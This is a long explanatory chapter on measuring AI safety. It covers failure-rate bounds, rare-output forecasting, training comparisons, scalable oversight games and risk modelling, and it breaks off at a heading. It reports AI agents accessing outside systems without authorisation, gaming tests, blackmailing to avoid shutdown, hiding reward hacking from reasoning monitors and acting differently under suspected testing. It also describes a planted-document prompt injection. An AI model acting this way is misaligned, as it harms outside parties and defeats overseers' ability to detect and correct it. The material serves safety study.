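Confidence that a system is flawless helps even more over long periods. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving n future trials as the probability that the system is flawless, plus the probability that it is flawed times (1 − q)ⁿ. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so someone who is rightly 90% sure that the software is flawless can expect at least a 90% chance that it never fails.

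Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works. Airbus A320s had flown more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might cover only a thousand. Regulators can't justify confidence in 62 million flights from a thousand, but they only need enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, that record supports confidence in a longer period with more aircraft. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to release a model in stages, as long as the model and its uses stay much the same as the release widens.

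A self-driving car's uses can change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes work that ties each stage of a car's release to a conservative forecast of failure-free driving. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old driving record is worth in a new setting. In its example, a car has completed 200 scenarios in the new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the conservative confidence in the car from 84% to only about 90%, and confidence then levels off. The ceiling depends on what the assessors believed at the start, including how the two settings compare, so more driving in the old setting can't raise it.

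To arrive at a figure like the 90%, Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given standard would ever fail because of a certain type of flaw, or counting how many such systems have been in service without such a failure. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the second approach. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no view about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row therefore give 90%, but only if all eight products are known to be flawless and the ninth is similar to them.

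For a small piece of software, a proof could help justify the 90%. The figure seems hard to justify for a language model's resistance to misuse, since Jones and colleagues found that a model has a small but real chance of giving a useful answer to many harmful requests it nearly always refuses. The idea of a flawless system fits better with a specific trait that a model might lack entirely, such as a hidden aim to sabotage safety work. But there is no set of earlier models that everyone agrees lacked the trait, so the figure would rest mainly on expert judgement.

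### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to sample

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can therefore sometimes measure how close a model came to a failure that didn't happen.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem. They estimated how often a particular token would be a very small model's top choice, given random inputs of a certain kind. One group of methods searched for inputs that produce the token, then corrected for how unusual those inputs were. Another recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from them. Both groups did better than guessing the same probability every time, and the search methods had the lower average error.

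Parulekar and Liu (2026) found problems with both groups of methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which tested probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and estimated zero. The best activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. They also point out that the earlier error scores were calculated after an adjustment that used the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

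Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method estimates the probability of each step separately and multiplies the results. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the best activation method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more than overestimates, the activation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. We can't yet conclude much from either result about large models or about harmful behaviour that can be worded in many ways.

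Jones and colleagues studied full-sized Claude models and behaviour closer to what developers worry about. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would respond in a particular bad way, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they looked at how the highest one grows as the number of queries increases.

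Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, −log Q(n) often falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Two more falls of a third bring it to about 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to have about a 1 in 60 chance of getting the bad response. The method can make this forecast even if no query in the original test produced that response.

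To study misuse, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, this fell to 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the data. The researchers also forecast which system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, but a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

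A developer can learn much more from these forecasts than from a count of zero failures. But the largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, far short of billions, and the test queries came from the same source as the deployment queries. Real attackers change their methods when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues left such changes to later work.

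### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. AI tests often fail on both counts.

Developers commonly run many variants of the same task, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. If 1,000 clean runs consist of 100 variants on each of ten tasks, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if all the variants of a task always succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that do office work, accounts for this in its margins of error by drawing repeated random samples from its 76 source tasks and keeping all the cases from each task together. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a large effect on conservative Bayesian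 results.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognising that it is being tested, can make its behaviour in tests differ from its behaviour in use. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other tests can reveal failures, so the bound becomes 3/[(1 − r)n]. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be under test. If r is 29%, the bound rises by about 40%, which a developer could offset by running more tests.

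That calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise a test whatever the test is about, but suspicion of being tested was more common in the scenarios that matter most. If a model recognised every test of a dangerous situation, a clean record over even a billion trials would give no evidence of how it behaves when the danger is real.

### Two incident counts from 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI found that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%), and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

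The interval applies only to the conditions of that test. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The 21% figure therefore provides almost no information about how often the model would act this way in ordinary use.

Even for those conditions, the interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 43 runs as independent. One agent posted public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Most of the unsanctioned actions were part of a single sustained line of activity. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence about the rate than nine unconnected runs would be.

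Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

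Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that isn't the chance of such an incident, because most of the transcripts came from situations where one was unlikely or impossible. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner, and one incident consisted of four runs against the same target. A useful rate would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs in which a model was trying to break into something and had an internet connection it wasn't supposed to have.

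Anthropic later simulated this kind of situation with an exercise that could not be solved within the rules. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would have behaved on the real internet. Evaluation awareness can evidently make a model behave worse in tests than in real use, as well as better, if the model takes a simulation as permission to do harm.

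A count also depends on how well the search recognises incidents. If it catches only a fraction s of them, finding none gives a bound of 3/(sn). Anthropic tested one of its regular monitors, which was separate from the search, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

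Anthropic had no warning from its tests before release. It had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the rules. Running them more times would have tightened the bounds only for the situations they already covered. Anthropic has since added such exercises, but it expects that other gaps remain. It describes building tests that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem.

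## Experiments that compare safety methods

A developer who can't show that failures are rare may still be able to show that a method makes them rarer. The most direct way is to train one copy of a model with the method and another without it, then give both the same test. If 22% of runs fail without the method and 3% fail with it, a hundred runs of each copy are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Detecting that a method has halved a failure rate of one in a million would take tens of millions of runs, so researchers build tests that provoke failures often enough to count. They then have to find out whether the method also reduces unprovoked failures.

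### Training on cases or on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to reduce such behaviour. In their main comparison, they gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training data and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three kinds of trap, which offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic published the traps after Claude Sonnet 4's early training on text had ended, so that training could not have included them. Without extra training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

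Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of similar traps and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted, but this only lowered the rate to 15%. They then collected new transcripts using extra instructions that led the model to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed the instructions before training. The model made the same choices in these transcripts but explained them more fully, and training on them lowered the rate to 3%.

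In the most efficient dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude answers in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The conversations contained no traps for the model.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the traps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Model resists similar traps | 30 million | 15% |
| Model resists and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
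| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Model advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the models differed on a broader automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on traps did not reduce misalignment on the audit, so it mostly removed the symptom that the trap test could detect. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had already used it on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

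Another comparison helps explain why the advice worked. Before training, Claude had rewritten every answer in the dataset to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Thequality of the answers therefore mattered much more than the subject of the conversations. It is less clear that the model improved because it learned reasons, as the title suggests, since rewriting could have changed other things about the answers. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

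They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This experiment used a different test and had a different starting rate, so its result can't be ranked directly against those in the table.

Later training could undo such gains. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by putting four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning (training with rewards). The versions with better alignment training kept their advantage, but the tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so the test was easy to pass. Tasks that a model can win by cheating would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on those.

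### Letting AI agents search for methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this kind of research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). For up to two days, an agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its score. It was not allowed to train on test questions or on the outputs of a stronger model.

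Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score it closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1. For each failure, the paper combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. According to an earlier version of the paper, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flawed goals), with 82% for deception.

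These figures are probably too high because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50% on a 200-question test, luck alone would give the best of them a score of about 59%. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the agents tried to exploit the bias. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

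The remedy is a new test that played no part in the selection. For all ten failures, the top method did better than no treatment on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour over several turns and another grades the result. In these tests, the chosen methods did better than no treatment on almost every failure. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found about training on traps.

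The treated models also scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues had a rule for rejecting methods that damaged a model's abilities, but their tests were so small that the rule could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Any one of the declines could be noise, but all ten scores fell, so some of the loss is probably real. The current version of the paper drops "reliably" from the title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved, where the earlier version described it as preserved.

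For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also tried ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best methods beat the best human idea every time. Anthropic puts the human result on deception at 20% of the gap. But each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents made many attempts with feedback. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that agents can find useful methods cheaply, but it doesn't show that their ideas are better than a person's.

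In a final experiment, closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Sonnet 5 had optimised directly against Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### From win rates to a probability of successful oversight

People will eventually need help supervising AI systems more capable than they are. One proposal, scalable oversight, is to have trusted weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how likely this is to work.

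In the experiments, language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis, one of which defends a false answer. Mafia is a party game about finding a hidden killer, and Wargames is a role-play about an AI trying to escape from the company that built it.

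Engels and colleagues used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for playing Guard (G) and one for playing Houdini (H). The probability that the Guard wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so an Elo gap is a difference in log-odds on another scale. They then fitted straight lines relating these ratings to each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The lines give a predicted win rate for any pair of models, including untested pairs.

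The final calculation is for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities for each step. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings, and the target is 800 points stronger than the first Guard. Overseeing the target in one step succeeds 9% of the time. Four steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, or 33% overall. Splitting the gap into five steps would lower the overall probability slightly, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller steps.

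When the target is 400 points stronger than the first Guard, the best possible chain under the fitted lines succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These percentages depend on several assumptions, including that the lines stay straight for stronger models. That seems doubtful in Backdoor Code, where stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Once nearly all backdoors work, Houdinis can't improve much more in this way. The percentages also depend on the steps being independent. If the same weakness decided the outcome of all four steps in the example above, they would succeed or fail together and the overall chance would be 76%, not 33%.

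The weakest assumption is that a Guard's victory makes the stronger model trustworthy enough to be the next Guard. Finding a backdoor in a program doesn't change the model that wrote it. Engels and colleagues never ran the whole chain, and their Houdinis were ordinary models told to play a deceptive role. The researchers hope that more realistic games will let the same calculation estimate the probability of losing control of a powerful AI. The present figures depend too much on the games for that. The slopes of the lines are more useful, since they suggest which tasks favour the overseer as models improve. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge, while in Backdoor Code attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did.

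### A penalty that made cheating harder to see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had mistakenly also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning, which made the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites this as an example of why Google does not penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

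Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

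If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many hacks as before, while a developer who only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The separate check on the solutions also matters to the diagnosis, because Google could not have learned from the reasoning alone that hacking had increased.

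### From fewer failures to a lower chance of catastrophe

A 95% cut in failures on a test may mean a much smaller cut in the chance of catastrophe, or even an increase. Suppose only 30% of dangerous misbehaviour is of a kind the test tracks, and half of the method's effect carries over to stronger models in real use. The method then removes about 14% of dangerous misbehaviour (95% × 30% × 50%). Suppose also that the method teaches the model to hide its misbehaviour, so monitors that used to catch 80% of it now catch only 50%. The share that escapes detection rises from 20% to 50%. Since 86% of the misbehaviour remains, the amount that escapes, and with it the risk, is about 2.1 times what it was (86% × 2.5).

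These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. An experiment can still justify a claim about whether a method raises or lowers a risk. Kutasov and colleagues give good reason to think that advice data reduces several kinds of misbehaviour in models like Claude Sonnet 4, and that it does so better than training on traps. To conclude that it also lowers the chance of catastrophe, a reader has to believe that the test tracks the harm, that the effect carries over beyond the experiment and that the method doesn't hide failures.

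Researchers can't check whether a test tracks catastrophic harm, because they have no catastrophes to compare it with. They can check it against lesser incidents, but Anthropic's audits did not foresee the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, which is discouraging. AI agents that search for safety methods may make the problem worse by optimising hard for whatever score they receive. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact and reports that the agents often misunderstood the spirit of a task when the researchers used a metric as a stand-in for it. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other failures may appear only after days of independent work, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment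 could improve more slowly than capability.

There is some evidence that effects can carry over to new settings. The advice data improved behaviour in traps that looked nothing like the training conversations, and the agents' methods worked on somewhat larger models. But training on traps did little to improve behaviour outside them, so a developer who has tested a method only on cases like its training data can't assume the gain extends to other cases. There is less evidence about stronger models. Anthropic applied its methods to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale and accept that these may work less well as models become more capable.

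We also do not know how well these gains survive long training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. If this method works on the largest models, developers could learn which parts of later training threaten a safety gain, instead of only finding out afterwards that the gain has been lost.

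To find out whether a method hides failures, developers need a measure of behaviour that the training did not target, as Google had when it examined the solutions themselves. They should also check whether the method increases evaluation awareness. In their experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that did. An audit becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose between methods, because the winning method is selected partly for how well it suits that audit, even if no model trained on it.

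Several experiments that agree are better evidence than one, but less so if they share a flaw. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Errors in different studies are likely to be correlated, because the agents share training and the experiments share assumptions and methods. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude models proposed the training methods, approved the code, ran the Petri audits and graded them. If five studies each had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all five misled would be one in 100,000. If they all relied on one grader with a 10% chance of a serious blind spot, that chance could be as high as one in ten.

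## Probabilistic risk assessment and the problem of linked failures

A controlled comparison can show how much a method reduces one kind of failure. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe also requires working out the steps that could lead to it and how likely each one is. Engineers do this with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they combine the probabilities of the individual events that make up an accident.

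*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces probabilistic risk assessment to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its analysts built their estimate from smaller events that were easier to observe than a catastrophe.

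### From an accident to a number

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its computer systems and wants to know how likely the agent is to destroy important data. The assessors first define the accident exactly, for example as the permanent loss of the company's customer records within one year. With a vaguer definition, such as "the agent does something harmful", they couldn't tell which events belong in the risk model.

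They then draw a fault tree, which works back from the accident to its causes. The company loses the records only if the agent issues a destructive command, the approval system lets it through and the backup fails. All three have to happen, so the assessors join them with an AND gate. The agent might issue the command because it misunderstood a task or because it followed malicious instructions hidden in a document. Either is enough, so they join these two causes with an OR gate.

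The next step is to assign probabilities. Suppose that each year a misunderstanding has a 6% chance of leading to such a command and hidden instructions have a 4% chance. The approval system misses 10% of destructive commands, and the backup fails 5% of the time. If all these events are independent, the OR gate gives 1 − (0.94 × 0.96), or about 9.8%. The AND gate multiplies this by 10% and by 5%, which gives 0.049%, or about one chance in 2,000 per year.

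An event tree runs the other way, from a first event to its possible outcomes. Here it starts with the destructive command.

| What happens after the command | Calculation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The approval system blocks it | 9.8% × 90% | 8.8% |
| It gets through, but the backup restores the records | 9.8% × 10% × 95% | 0.93% |
| It gets through and the backup fails | 9.8% × 10% × 5% | 0.049% |

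The event tree also predicts about 180 blocked commands for every permanent loss. These near misses are frequent enough that a company with many agents could count them to check part of the tree long before it lost any records.

The inputs are estimates, so assessors usually replace each one with a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each range, does the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the 90% ranges for the 9.8%, the 10% and the 5% each run from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. If the three errors are unrelated and follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the final answer runs from about one in 14,000 to one in 300. The average is about one in 1,000, twice the original estimate, because tripling a risk adds more than dividing it by three takes away.

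If the same optimism or pessimism affected all three inputs, their errors would go in the same direction. The range would then run from about one in 55,000 to one in 75. The expected risk would be roughly one in 280, almost four times as high as with unrelated errors, even though the central estimates would be the same.

### A chain of premises

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a similar decomposition to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in ways people did not intend will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He considered systems that can make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or scientific research.

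He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
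| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these figures subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%. He didn't update the six figures, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Someone who now considers the first two premises nearly certain but keeps his other figures also gets about 10%.

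A common objection is that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of stages makes almost anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 75%.

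One explanation is that the stages were linked. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. An observer who can't tell which would put the chance of passing the first stage at 50%. Using 50% for all six stages gives a 1.6% chance of passing them all, but the true chance is about 27%, because a strong candidate passes all six more than half the time. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, and has about an 81% chance of passing the other two. Conditional probabilities allow for this in principle, but Arbital argues that people rarely update enough when they only imagine success at the earlier stages.

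People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. If each of six stages really has a 90% chance and a cautious forecaster gives each one 70%, the product drops from 53% to 12%. Other routes to the same outcome may also skip a stage.

Carlsmith had anticipated all three problems. He accepted that his product was a lower bound, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit the premises. He also rewrote the argument with only three premises and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent between the versions. But he pointed out that a short chain can hide conditions that must hold. The opposite error is also possible, as the title of the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Someone who lists six routes to disaster and gives each an independent 10% chance gets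 a total of 47%, which is far too high if the six are mostly the same route described in different ways.

The objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk. The chain is more useful for seeing where a safety measure would act. If new training methods halved the 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build, the product would also halve, whatever the other figures were. This assumes the later probabilities stay the same, which they might not, because developers who thought the problem was easier might deploy their systems with less care.

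### Hazards, pathways and bands

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method works badly for AI because a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and a capable system may discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing AI this way to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

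Their framework therefore starts by classifying hazards into four categories. Three cover the system's capabilities, specialised knowledge and affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act). The fourth covers what the system could harm, including individuals, society and the natural world. Assessors work through the categories one aspect at a time, imagining that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, holding everything else constant and asking what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence as well as from error, because a system that plans well but overlooks side effects can do more damage than one that plans badly.

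For each serious hazard, assessors trace a pathway from the system to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant adds documents to its store of information, and an attacker plants a misleading document there. The assistant later retrieves that document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions in it and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can trace the pathway forwards with an event tree or backwards from the harm with a fault tree, and doing both may reveal steps they would miss by using only one.

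They then place the severity and likelihood of each pathway in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A software tool combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Likelihood bands suit a subject with so little data, but they measure improvement poorly. If each band covers a factor of ten, a safeguard that halves a risk will often leave it in the same band, while a trivial change can move a risk near the edge of one band into the next. Uncertainty also grows with each step in a pathway. If assessors can only place the probability of each of three steps within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The framework is therefore better at finding pathways that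 nobody has studied than at showing how much safer a system has become.

### From benchmark scores to losses from cyberattacks

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published a set of papers with a more numerical approach. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected damage in a year as

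number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Modest changes can have a large combined effect because the formula multiplies its factors. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline in which attackers get no significant help from AI. They based it on past incidents and other data from before criminals used AI widely. They then represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their dependencies in which new evidence updates every linked probability. The top of the diagram shows an AI system's results on one or both of two public tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks. Arrows lead from these results to the number of attackers, the other quantities and the individual steps of an attack.

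To find an attack's chance of success, the model multiplies the probabilities of its steps:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B).

Here sᵢ means that the attacker succeeds at step i, and B is the AI's benchmark result. The attacker has to succeed at every step. The probability of success at each step depends on success at the previous step and on B, so the model allows for a better AI helping with many steps at once.

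Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, and a language model role-playing as experts gave them on a larger scale. The simulation drew values from these estimates thousands of times to produce a range of yearly losses. Each draw took all its values from a single expert, since an expert who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage, and mixing values from different experts would lose that link.

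The models produced these main results:

- With the best AI systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.
- With an AI that could reliably do all the tasks in both tests, the estimates were significantly higher again.
- All four factors contributed to the increase across the scenarios, and none of them dominated.
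- AI helped more with three of the 14 categories of attack step than with the other 11, but it did not consistently help novices more than skilled attackers, or the reverse.

For the scenario with both kinds of estimate, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their probability estimates differed by no more than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three such quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large.

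Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, and a gap that large is reason enough to agree. Both benchmarks also test technical skills, but the risk models use them to estimate steps such as deceiving people, for which no suitable benchmark existed. The models' structure is more useful than their totals because a developer can see which input drives a result and design an experiment to measure it. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so they describe the risk without working safeguards. To estimate how much a safeguard helps, a developer would have to add it to the network and decide how its failures relate to the rest of the network.

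### Safeguards that fail together

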